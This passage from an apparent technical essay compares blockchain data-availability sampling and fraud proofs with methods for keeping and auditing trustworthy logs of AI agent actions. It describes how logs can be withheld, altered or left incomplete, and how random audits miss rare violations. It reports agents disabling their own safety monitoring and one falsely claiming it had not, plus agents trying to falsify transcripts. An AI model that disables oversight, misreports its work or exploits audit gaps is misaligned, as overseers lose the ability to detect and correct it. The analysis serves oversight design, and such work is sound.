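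Rollups discourage false alarms with bonds. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, notes that validators lose their stake if a challenge turns out to be mistaken. This is fair when a rerun settles the question, but it discourages honest challenges when the verdict depends on judgement. If a successful challenge earns R and a failed one costs B, challenging pays only when the chance of winning exceeds

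B / (R + B)

With a $50 reward and a $200 bond, a challenger must be more than 80% sure of winning to expect a profit. Someone motivated by money would not dispute an email on which reviewers split 60 to 40. If 1% of sessions contained a problem, the GLM-5.3 monitor that Sun and colleagues tested would raise about 29 false alerts for each correct one. Such a monitor would break even only if the bond were under 3.5% of the reward, which is too little to deter anyone from filing false alarms on purpose. Limits based on a challenger's past accuracy suit judgement calls better than bonds do.

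### What an agent can lose

An agent owns nothing it could forfeit, so any bond has to come from its operator, as in the designs of Hua and colleagues and of Bindschaedler and colleagues. The operator can respond to the threat of losing the bond by choosing a more reliable model, narrowing the agent's permissions or adding approvals. In the deterrence condition, G is then the money the operator saves by skipping those precautions. A financial penalty is weaker within one company, because charging one department's budget doesn't make the company as a whole poorer. Taking away an agent's permissions may matter more to the team that runs it.

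Developers can also penalise the model in training. After a detected violation, the training software gives the run a low score and adjusts the model to make similar behaviour less likely. This can partly substitute for deterrence, and it requires neither money nor a model that calculates its expected losses. But it depends just as heavily on detection. With an audit rate of 1% and reviewers who recognise 80% of violations, 992 violations in 1,000 go unpenalised. If each of those gained one point by helping to finish the task, the penalty for a detected violation would have to exceed 124 points for violations to score worse on average. With a smaller penalty, training would favour violations, especially the kinds that reviewers miss.

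A training penalty also comes too late to prevent the action that prompted it, and it costs the operator nothing directly. It provides no money to compensate the owner of a deleted database or to pay the challenger who found the deletion.

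## Sampling to check that data has been published

Even a challenger with enough money and a good reason to check a block cannot prove fraud without the block's data. A dishonest block producer can therefore protect an invalid block by publishing its header but withholding some of its transactions.

The producer can also release the data much later. Al-Bassam and colleagues point out that full nodes would then find the block invalid only after other people's payments depended on it, and those payments would have to be undone too.

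*Foundations of Data Availability Sampling*, by Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner, explains that a full node can prove that a transaction broke the rules but can't prove that data is missing. If a node reports a missing piece and the producer then publishes it, anyone who looks later sees a complete block and can't tell whether the producer withheld the piece or the node lied. Each light client therefore has to check availability itself, without downloading the whole block.

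Mathematical proofs of correctness don't solve this problem either, because they can show that the new balances are right without revealing them. If the producer withheld the block's data, account holders might lack the hashes they need to prove their balances to the ledger, and could permanently lose access to their coins.

### Why a small gap is hard to find

The simplest check is to request a few pieces of the block at random. Suppose a block has 1,024 pieces of 256 bytes each, and the producer hides one of them, which is enough to conceal a 225-byte transaction that creates money. A light client that requests 15 different pieces has a 1.5% chance of requesting the hidden one. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to request 1,014 of the 1,024 pieces.

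Adding more clients doesn't help much. If 1,000 clients each request 15 pieces, about 15 of them will ask for the hidden piece and get no answer. The rest will accept the block, and the 15 can't prove to them that anything is wrong.

### Adding redundancy with an erasure code

An erasure code adds extra pieces to the data, so that anyone can rebuild all of it from only some of the pieces. Ledgers commonly use a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the pieces as points on a curve. If the data consist of two numbers, 3 and 5, the curve is a straight line, and the producer extends it to get two more numbers, 7 and 9. Any two of the four numbers, together with their positions, determine the line and therefore the other two numbers.

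For k pieces, the curve is a polynomial of degree less than k. The producer extends the k pieces to 2k, and any k of the 2k are enough to rebuild the rest. Real codes use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, so the values don't keep growing.

The producer of the 1,024-piece block now has to commit to 2,048 pieces. If the producer hides one piece, anyone can recalculate it from the others. To make any of the data unrecoverable, the producer has to hide at least 1,025 pieces, just over half. Each random draw then has about a one in two chance of hitting a hidden piece, and the chance that ten draws all miss is less than one in 1,000.

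### Redundant pieces that don't fit

These odds hold only if the producer calculated the extra pieces correctly. Suppose it commits to 3, 5, 7 and 10 instead. It can supply every piece on request, and each one matches the Merkle root, so the samplers (the clients that request random pieces) detect nothing wrong. But someone who rebuilds the data from the 7 and the 10 gets 1 and 4 for the first two numbers instead of 3 and 5. The producer can then hide the original data, and nobody can recover them from the extra pieces.

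One defence is a fraud proof for the encoding. With the code described so far, the checker would have to redo the whole encoding, so the proof would be as large as the original data. Al-Bassam and colleagues reduce it by arranging the pieces in a square grid and extending the grid in both directions. Here is a grid with four original numbers at the top left:

```
 3    5  |   7    9
 4    8  |  12   16
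---------+----------
 5   11  |  17   23
 6   14  |  22   30
```

The pieces in each row and column should lie on a straight line, and the producer commits to each row and column separately. If the pieces in a row don't lie on a line, a full node sends the light client enough of them to rebuild the row, with their Merkle proofs. The client rebuilds the row and compares the result with the row's root. The proof takes 12,320 bytes for a 0.25 MB block and 26,688 bytes for a 1 MB block, so quadrupling the block size only about doubles the proof size. The client has to wait briefly for any such proof before it accepts a block, and it depends on at least one honest full node to send it.

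The other defence is a polynomial commitment, which fixes the curve instead of a list of pieces. Each piece comes with a short proof that it lies on the curve, so the producer can't supply a valid proof for the 10 in the example above. The client needs no challenger or waiting period. Ethereum uses a type called KZG, after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. KZG's setup uses a secret number that nobody may keep, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Hall-Andersen and colleagues also designed schemes that avoid this setup by using only hash functions, but they need somewhat more communication.

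### The odds in two dimensions

A grid gives a dishonest producer slightly more room to hide data. In the 4 × 4 example, suppose the producer publishes only the top row and the left column, which contain seven numbers. Every other row and column then has only one visible number, which is too few to determine a line. If the producer also reveals the 8, anyone can complete the second row. Every column then has at least two known numbers, so they can fill in the rest of the grid. The producer must therefore hide at least nine of the 16 numbers.

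The same reasoning applies to a grid of 2k × 2k pieces. To keep one piece hidden, the producer has to hide at least k + 1 pieces in its row, or anyone could rebuild the row. Each of those pieces also belongs to a column, so the producer has to hide at least k + 1 pieces in each of those columns. The producer therefore has to hide at least (k + 1)² of the 4k² pieces, just over a quarter in a large grid.

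If a sampler requests s different pieces, the chance that it misses all the hidden ones is

(1 − q/N) × (1 − q/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − q/(N − s + 1))

where q = (k + 1)² and N = 4k². For a large grid this is close to (3/4)ˢ.

When k is 32, the producer has to hide 1,089 of 4,096 pieces, and 15 draws have a 99.0% chance of detecting this. As the grid grows, the probability falls towards 98.7%. Al-Bassam and colleagues give "more than 99%" for both k = 32 and k = 256, but their formula gives 98.7% for k = 256, where reaching 99% takes 16 draws.

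The table compares the three methods when the producer hides as little as it can. The first column uses the 1,024-piece block, and the other two use the limits for large blocks.

| Draws | Chance of missing: no erasure code | Chance of missing: one dimension | Chance of missing: two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.1% | 23.7% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 98.5% | 0.003% | 1.3% |
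| 20 | 98.0% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

The grid requires more draws than the one-dimensional code, but each draw downloads little data. For a 1 MB block, a reply with its Merkle proof takes 368 bytes, and the header with all the row and column roots takes 4,224 bytes. A sampler that makes 15 draws therefore downloads less than 10 kB, about 1% of the block.

### Enough samplers to rebuild the block

Even when every sampler's requests succeed, others can recover the block only if the samplers together hold enough different pieces to rebuild it and pass them on to full nodes. If only 50 samplers request 15 pieces each from the 4,096-piece grid, they request at most 750 different pieces, so the producer can answer every request and still keep the block unrecoverable.

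In that grid, any 3,008 different pieces are always enough to rebuild the block. Random draws often repeat pieces already collected, so the samplers need about 5,600 draws to collect that many with 99% probability. Al-Bassam and colleagues calculate that this takes 561 samplers making ten draws each, or 280 making 20. For a grid with 65,536 pieces, it takes about 4,500 samplers making 20 draws each. The number of samplers needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the block, while the number of draws each sampler needs barely changes.

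The samplers also need a reliable network. Feist, Herold and colleagues note in *Robust Distributed Arrays* that researchers have studied the codes and the cryptography much more closely than the network that delivers the pieces. If 1% of requests fail by accident, 14% of samplers making 15 draws will see at least one failure and wrongly reject an available block. Repeating each failed request once reduces that share to about 0.15% if failures are independent, but an outage may affect both attempts.

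### Answering only some requests

A dishonest producer can also answer requests selectively, serving the first samplers in full and stopping just before the network has enough pieces to rebuild the block. In the 4,096-piece grid, with 15 draws per sampler, it can satisfy roughly the first 360 samplers. All of them accept a block that nobody can recover, while most later samplers detect the problem.

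Al-Bassam and colleagues suggest hiding who sends each request. If requests arrive anonymously and in random order, for example through a network that mixes messages from many users, the producer can't tell which ones came from the same sampler. It still has to refuse some requests to keep the block hidden, but it can't target particular samplers, so each is equally likely to receive a refusal.

Real networks often can't guarantee such anonymity, according to *DAS*, Raynor and Zhou's analysis for EigenDA (a service that stores data for rollups). Raynor and Zhou assume instead that the producer sees every request, knows who sent it, and only then decides which pieces to release.

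### When the producer sees every request first

EigenDA uses a one-dimensional code with much more redundancy. It expands 1,024 pieces to 8,192, a coding rate of 1/8, and any 1,024 of the 8,192 are enough to rebuild the data. Each honest observer requests six pieces at random. The producer succeeds in withholding the data if it can satisfy at least one-eighth of the observers while releasing fewer than 1,024 different pieces.

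Raynor and Zhou show that 2,686 honest observers are enough to make this practically impossible. One-eighth of them, or 336 observers, make 2,016 requests in total. To succeed, the producer has to find 336 observers whose requests overlap so much that they cover fewer than 1,024 different pieces.

The proof has three steps:

1. Count the ways to choose which 1,024 pieces to release. There are at most about 10¹³⁴⁰.
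2. Fix one of these choices. A given observer's six requests all fall within it with probability (1/8)⁶, or one in 262,144. The chance that this happens to at least 336 of the 2,686 observers is at most about 10⁻¹³⁸⁰.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The chance that any choice works is at most about 10⁻³⁹, which is less than 1 in 2¹²⁸.

The calculation allows for the producer's late decision by adding up the chances for every choice it could make. The network needs fewer observers when each one requests more pieces. It needs 4,791 observers if each makes four requests, but only 542 if each makes 24.

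The guarantee covers only the observers as a group, because the producer can still choose one observer and fool it every time by answering its six requests and nothing else. The observers therefore have to compare their findings. If fewer than one-eighth of them received everything they asked for, they should treat the data as missing. They must also exclude the false identities of a Sybil attack from the count, since these would all report success.

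### What a sampling scheme has to guarantee

Before Hall-Andersen and colleagues, researchers had described sampling schemes only informally. Their definitions cover three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the producer and the network behave honestly, every sampler accepts, and enough samplers can together rebuild the original data.
- **Soundness:** if enough samplers accept, someone can rebuild some data from the pieces they downloaded, except with negligible probability.
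- **Consistency:** two groups of samplers with the same commitment can't rebuild different data.

Soundness requires a group of samplers because a single sampler downloads only part of the block. Soundness would be useless without consistency, because a rebuilding program could satisfy it by returning the same default file whenever rebuilding failed. The wrongly encoded sequence 3, 5, 7, 10 breaks consistency because rebuilding from different pieces gives different data.

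Both security properties have to hold even when the producer sees each request before answering it. A stronger version, called subset-soundness, also lets the attacker choose which samplers' pieces reach the party that rebuilds the block. This covers an attacker that controls part of the network and drops some messages.

Hall-Andersen and colleagues add a way to hold the producer responsible for false encoding. If the producer signs its commitment, and re-encoding the rebuilt data gives a different commitment, the pieces and the signature prove that the producer encoded the data wrongly. The ledger can then take the producer's deposit and use it to pay for publishing the data in full. This works only when the samplers have enough pieces to rebuild something, so it can't prove ordinary withholding.

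### Ethereum's PeerDAS

Ethereum introduced sampling in its Fusaka upgrade, which the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled for 3 December 2025. The sampling system, PeerDAS, checks blobs, which are 128 KiB packages of data that rollups post to Ethereum. Before the upgrade, every node downloaded every blob, and a block could hold at most nine. The announced schedule raised the limit to 15 on 9 December and to 21 on 7 January 2026.

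PeerDAS applies a one-dimensional code to each blob. According to Consensys' *PeerDAS*, this doubles the blob's size and divides it into 128 parts. *EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024) places the blobs in rows, so each column contains one part of every blob. Any 64 of the 128 columns are enough to rebuild all the blobs. An ordinary node checks at least eight columns, which for 21 blobs means downloading about 344 kB instead of 2.75 MB.

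KZG commitments allow PeerDAS to encode data in one dimension without needing large fraud proofs for bad encoding. In *A Documentation of Ethereum’s PeerDAS*, Wagner and Zapico proved that PeerDAS meets the definitions of Hall-Andersen and colleagues, but part of their proof relied on an idealised model of what an attacker can compute. Their later paper, *Proving the Security of PeerDAS without the AGM* (2025), removes the need for that model.

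If a producer hides 65 columns at random, a node that checks eight has about a 1 in 370 chance of missing them all. But PeerDAS assigns each node a set of columns to store according to the node's public identifier, so requests aren't secret and a producer can work out in advance which columns each node will check. The risk therefore depends on how many nodes the producer could fool by choosing its targets carefully.

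Benedikt and Francesco, in *Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions*, answer it with a calculation much like the one for EigenDA. For n nodes that each check s columns, the chance that a producer can fool a fraction ε of them is at most

C(n, εn) × C(128, 63) × 2^(−s × ε × n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first factor counts the groups of nodes that the producer could target, and the second counts the sets of columns that it could release. The third limits the chance that all the requests of one such group fall within one such set.

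If each of 10,000 nodes checks seven columns, the chance of fooling 5% of them is below one in a billion. Nodes need to check more than one column only because the producer can choose which nodes to fool. If it had to name the 500 nodes in advance, one column each would be enough. PeerDAS requires at least eight columns, so it meets the 5% target. Benedikt and Francesco also suggest a stricter target of 1%, for which the formula gives ten columns.

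The target matters because a fooled node may vote for a block it should reject. Ethereum's consensus procedure can tolerate just under a third of nodes being malicious. If a producer can fool another 5%, the safe limit for malicious nodes falls to about 28%.

Wagner and Zapico describe PeerDAS as a step towards two-dimensional sampling, in which nodes would request single cells of a grid instead of whole columns. For 128 blobs, Benedikt and Francesco calculate that each node would download 287 KB this way, compared with 1,834 KB under the current column design. A grid would also let small nodes repair one row or column each, whereas rebuilding under PeerDAS needs a node that holds at least half of the columns. But a one-dimensional code with much smaller cells would need only 220 KB per node, so the grid isn't clearly better.

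Sampling has not removed every limit on capacity. *Block & Blob Propagation with PeerDAS* reports that blocks with more blobs still took longer to spread after the first increase in the blob limit, and mentions a hope of reaching 72 blobs a block within 2026. As of late November 2026, Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

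### Data can be available and still be wrong

Celestia, a ledger built mainly to publish data for other systems, uses a two-dimensional grid and relies on fraud proofs to protect light clients from bad encoding. Celestia's *Fraud Proofs* specifies that nodes voting on blocks also rebuild the grid and check the encoding themselves. As of version 1.0.0, however, the protocol had no fraud proofs for invalid balances. A light client could therefore check that a block's data were available, but had to trust the majority of voting nodes on whether the block's transactions were valid.

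Sampling tests only whether people can obtain the data, so no sampling scheme can show that a block is valid. Suppose a producer publishes the false block in which Ana sends Ben 4 coins but still has all 10 of her own. If the producer encodes the block correctly and answers every request, every sampler will accept it, and exposing the extra coins will still require a fraud proof.

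## Missing and withheld records of agent actions

A false block can pass every availability check, and so can a false log of what agents did. Suppose a customer complains that a company's support agent emailed the customer's contract to a competitor on Tuesday. The overseer holds the Merkle root for Tuesday's batch and asks the agents' operator for the record of that email. Four different failures could leave the complaint unsettled:

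| Failure | What happened | What the overseer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld record | The operator committed to the record but won't release it, or has lost it | Nothing, although the root covers the record |
| Altered record | Software replaced the competitor's address with the customer's before the operator committed to the batch | A false record that matches the root |
| Unrecorded action | The agent sent the email by a route that nothing logged | A batch that doesn't mention the email |
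| Insufficient record | The log is accurate but has no field for approvals | Proof of the email, but not of whether anyone authorised it |

Missing and withheld records are easy to confuse, and a dishonest operator can exploit that by claiming that a withheld record never existed. A commitment that includes the number of records makes this harder. An operator that committed to 1,024 records can still refuse to produce record 417, but it can't claim that the record never existed.

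Availability sampling helps only with withheld records, because an erasure code protects only the data that entered it. For example, the small code that extends 3 and 5 with 7 and 9 would extend 3 and 6 with 9 and 12. If the true log was 3 and 5 but the software stored 3 and 6, any two of the four resulting numbers would rebuild the false log. Every sampler would get a valid answer, and the false log would survive even if half the pieces disappeared. Likewise, if an agent took 1,000 actions and the software recorded 999, the code could protect only those 999 records.

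### What a sealed log can prove

Hash chains, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, have the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports tests of edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last event, because no later entry depended on it. Adding Merkle roots exposed those as well. In all of these tests, the attacker changed a log that had been correct when the software wrote it.

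In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually keeps the log, records something false from the start. They made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, though each looked complete.

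Careful reading doesn't reliably detect changes to records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

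Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a stronger seal on the log can't reveal omitted actions either. Suppose a log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log and its signatures are identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both. The claim "every email had approval" is true in the first case and false in the second, so the method can avoid error only by answering that the log can't settle the question.

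To prove that an email was sent without approval, the overseer needs only the authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it. To support the claim that every email had approval, the overseer needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, kept by someone other than the operator being checked.

### Who writes the record

Agents usually describe their own work in a closing message to the user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. The method somewhat exaggerates the gap because it matches each statement to at most one action, so "I read the configuration files" counts as reading one file. An overseer can't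 use these messages as a record of the agent's actions, though summaries aren't expected to list everything.

A log from the agent's own software has far more detail. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a tool that runs inside the agent's program and logs the start and end of each function call, with summaries of the inputs and results. If logging fails, the action still goes ahead. This is sensible for debugging, because a logging failure shouldn't crash the program, but it means that an agent can keep acting without leaving a record.

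In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of signatures or tamper protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared.

The record can also come from the tool the agent calls, or from the infrastructure beneath both:

| Writer | What it can record | What it can omit |
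|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Instructions, context, tool calls and results | Anything, by mistake or on purpose |
| The tool or service | The request it received and its response | Actions that didn't use it, and the agent's reasons for the request |
| The infrastructure | Messages to and from the model, programs started, files changed | Anything that takes another route, and often what an action meant |

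In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls sign a receipt and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. The agent's owner can then collect the receipts without trusting the agent or its operator. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond to create. It contains only hashes of the request and response, so the owner must get the originals from another source to know what the agent sent.

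An agent that deletes a file on its own computer calls no outside service, so the deletion generates no receipt. A service could also collude with the operator, and a log that holds 20 matching receipts could return only ten, each with a valid proof. The owner can guard against withheld receipts by downloading the whole log or requiring services to publish in several logs. The bigger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the system.

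Dai and colleagues kept their independent record at the infrastructure level, where a proxy logged all traffic to the model and a separate process logged every program started and every file changed. They compared this record with the harness's own to find what the harness had left out or added. On 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised alerts on only 15 unaltered records, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls from all 15.

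The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in an earlier set until the researchers exempted text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert false entries. Over two rounds of 50 attempts each, the comparison caught all 65 entries with new text but none of the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter version, which lets a record use each genuine sentence only once, caught all 50 entries in the second round after a one-line repair. However, it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original comparison flagged none.

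The proxy alone isn't enough, because the results it records can already be false. In another experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the proxy recorded a pass. The process log still contained the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, which exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. The tasks all involved coding and lasted at most seven minutes. They ran in a closed environment where the proxy was the only way out, and an agent with another way out could act without being recorded.

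Comparing two records can also reveal a mismatch without showing its cause. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent an account that nobody else can use would rule out the last explanation.

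### Demanding a record

A second record can reveal that something is missing, but it doesn't make an operator release a record it has committed to. An availability challenge pushes the operator to release it by letting anyone demand the record and treating no response as a failure.

*A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for rollups that post only a hash of each batch to the main ledger. A sequencer orders transactions and groups them into batches, and a data availability committee stores the batches and supplies them on request. If enough committee members conspired, they could sign a hash, refuse to reveal the batch, and post a new state in which they owned everyone's coins, which nobody else could dispute without the data.

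The challenge works as follows:

1. Committee members who vouch for a batch each put down a stake.
2. Before the batch becomes final, a challenger puts down a stake and demands the data.
3. A member who vouched for the batch posts the compressed data on the ledger, with the committee's signatures.
4. If the challenger disputes the data, the two sides repeatedly halve the run of a fixed program that decompresses the data, rebuilds the Merkle tree and compares its root with the posted hash.
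5. If nobody posts the data in time, or the challenger shows that they are wrong, the members who vouched for the batch lose their stakes and the ledger discards it.

A full node can't prove that a producer withheld data in the past, but this scheme doesn't require such proof. Either the data become public now or the batch has no effect. One honest challenger is enough to force this outcome, even if every committee member is corrupt.

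Posting the data costs money, so each member would rather let another do it. Capretto and colleagues therefore make all members pay into a "communal stake" in advance. Each challenge uses up part of this stake, so a member saves nothing by staying silent.

The challenge can't expose a sequencer that ignores someone's transaction, because the sequencer might still include it later. Unrecorded agent actions are similarly hard to expose, because there is no committed item to demand. An overseer can partly solve this by setting a deadline. If every payment must appear in the log within an hour, the overseer can prove a breach with a bank's receipt and a complete log that lacks the payment.

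For agents, an auditor could demand a specific record and give the operator a day to produce it with its Merkle proof. An overseer can't cancel an email that has already reached a competitor the way a ledger can cancel a transaction, so the operator needs some other reason to respond. Under the insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues, a provider that fails to produce its records loses the dispute. The penalty for a missing record also has to be large enough. If a proven violation costs the operator $9,000 and a missing record costs $1,000, a guilty operator will deliberately lose the record.

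Treating missing records as proof of misconduct can be unfair, because honest operators lose data too. In another of Zhao's examples, a company loses a server's list of approvals when it moves its storage. Zhao would call the agent's conduct undecidable and report the loss as a separate fault. An overseer can do the same and still penalise the operator for the loss, which keeps the incentive to preserve records without making an unsupported finding about the agent.

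### When the overseer owns the servers

An overseer that owns the servers rarely needs availability challenges or sampling, because it can copy every record as the software writes it and, unlike a light client, can usually store everything it needs to check. The 130 billion tokens that agents produced in the Navier–Stokes run would take roughly 520 GB at four bytes each, which fits on a single disk.

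An overseer has to keep its logs of agents' actions, and the software that writes them, where the agents can't change them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken ordinary instructions as permission, and that one then falsely told its user it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An overseer therefore has reason to restrict agents' access to monitoring even if it doesn't suspect them of scheming.

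The case for a challenge is stronger when one organisation runs the agents and another bears the risk. A hospital that hires a vendor's booking agents can't inspect the vendor's servers, and the vendor may prefer that an embarrassing record go missing. The simplest remedy is a contract that requires the vendor to send the hospital a copy of each record immediately. If the records contain secrets that the hospital shouldn't see, the vendor can keep them and send only commitments, and the hospital can have the right to demand that particular records be shown to a referee. Sampling is worthwhile only if many parties need to know that a large store of records is recoverable and none of them can hold a full copy.

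### What a record has to contain

Even a complete, honestly kept log may lack what a referee needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five properties that an agent system needs before an audit can reach a defensible verdict:

| Property | What the auditor has to establish | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log shows a database query but not its terms or results |
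| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances | The log omits that a filter blocked the agent's first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | The rule requires approval, and the log has no field for it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Anyone with database access can edit the log unnoticed |

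Nian and colleagues prove, for the third property, that if a rule depends on a fact that none of the relevant records contain, no one can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events the log holds. For example, no one can tell from ten thousand purchase records with no approval field whether a manager approved the $620 order.

Recording the extra fields needn't slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. However, Aegis recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of people and agents behind the request.

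Records of agent actions commonly lack information about authorisation because developers designed most tracing tools for debugging. Nian and colleagues find that approvals and handovers between agents are often missing or poorly represented. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that general tracing software can carry any extra information a developer attaches, but has no standard way to show whose authority an action relied on.

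*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action, and only one described how someone could contest it. Some systems may have controls that their documents don't mention.

An approval field also has to identify what the person approved. Zhao describes an agent that logs a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, then sends a file to a journalist. The company's rule requires an approval, stored on a separate server, that names the recipient and the exact file. The click doesn't meet that rule, although it might well appear as "approved" in a debugging log. A draft internet standard that Zhao reviews has a similar gap because its minimum audit fields include the action but not details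 such as the recipient.

Regulation doesn't yet settle which records to keep. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim about an agent.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a system similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The proposal was prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents tried to falsify or delete parts of their transcripts. Software would capture important events, convert each to a standard format so that the same event always gives the same hash, and store the hash on a ledger outside the agents' environment. It would store hashes of approvals, permission changes and outside tool calls immediately, while those of routine messages could wait for a periodic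 batch.

An agent that can write to the log can change an entry until its hash reaches the ledger, which can take up to an hour with hourly batches. Brömme acknowledges that the design can't recover an event that nobody captured or that someone replaced before capture. The proposal describes an architecture without an implementation or tests, so it doesn't show how often capture would fail.

### The privacy cost of fuller records

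A fuller record exposes more people's information. The support agent's email told one courier about Ms Okafor's chemotherapy. If the log stores the full email, every reviewer who opens the record learns about it too. Logs can also reveal a lot about the employees who give agents instructions, and Shi and DiFranzo note research in which record-keeping for accountability led to resistance at work and concerns about surveillance.

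Brömme would keep the contents in restricted storage and publish only hashes, but a hash alone can reveal the contents of a short record. If a record contains one of 10,000 customer numbers and either "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash all 20,000 combinations and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

Figuera encrypts the contents of receipts, but an observer can see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same authorisation. Someone who can't read the bookings could still count how often an agent used a clinic's booking service. If the owner loses the encryption key, all past receipts become unreadable. An operator that holds the only key can withhold every record while answering every sampler's request for the encrypted pieces.

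If a company erases a record at a customer's request, the old Merkle root still covers it, so a later auditor can't tell whether the company erased the record or is withholding it. The company could keep a signed note of the date and reason for the deletion, but it could also write such a note to hide misconduct. Having someone outside the agents' team approve each deletion would make that harder.

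The most direct protection is to record less. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to check the rule, with limits on who can access it and how long it is stored. For a $500 spending limit, those fields might be the order number, the amount and the approval. This works when someone knows in advance what the reviewer will need to check. But a reviewer needs the details of all three code changes to discover that, though each looked harmless, they exposed customers' passwords, and nobody would have known in advance which details to keep.

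## Random audits of what agents did

An overseer with trustworthy records still has to choose which ones to read. Agents can't predict a random choice, but random sampling is much weaker for auditing conduct than for checking availability. A light client can test a whole block's availability with about 15 random requests. A producer has to hide at least a quarter of the pieces to make erasure-coded data unrecoverable, so the requests almost always hit a missing piece. An agent doesn't have to misbehave that often. It can delete one database among 100,000 harmless actions, and nearly every small sample would miss the deletion.

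### The odds of drawing a bad action

Suppose the overseer selects each record with probability p, the audit rate, and k of the records contain bad actions. Each bad action escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of selecting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A reviewer may read a bad record and miss the fault. If reviewers recognise a share d of the bad actions they read, and their mistakes are independent, p × d replaces p in the formula. The table shows results for 100,000 actions at a 1% audit rate, which means reading about 1,000 records.

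| Bad actions | Audit selects at least one | Reviewer recognises at least one (d = 80%) | Reviewer recognises at least one (d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 55% | 39% |
| 459 | 99% | 97.5% | 90% |

The total number of actions doesn't appear in the formula. Auditing 1% of a million actions takes ten times as many reviews as auditing 1% of 100,000, but is no better at finding ten bad ones. If only one action is bad, the overseer has to read 99% of the log to have a 99% chance of selecting it.

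Random audits are better at showing that misconduct is uncommon than at ruling it out. If reviewers check 1,000 random records from a log of 100,000, miss nothing, and find no violations, the overseer can be 95% confident that the log contains fewer than about 300 violations. That limit is useful for minor policy breaches, but much less so for violations like deleting a database, where even one can do serious damage.

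The recognition rate d is also hard to estimate because it can vary with the kind of record. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48% among the longest. These figures are for successes rather than violations, but an overseer who measures d on short, simple records still shouldn't assume that it holds for long ones.

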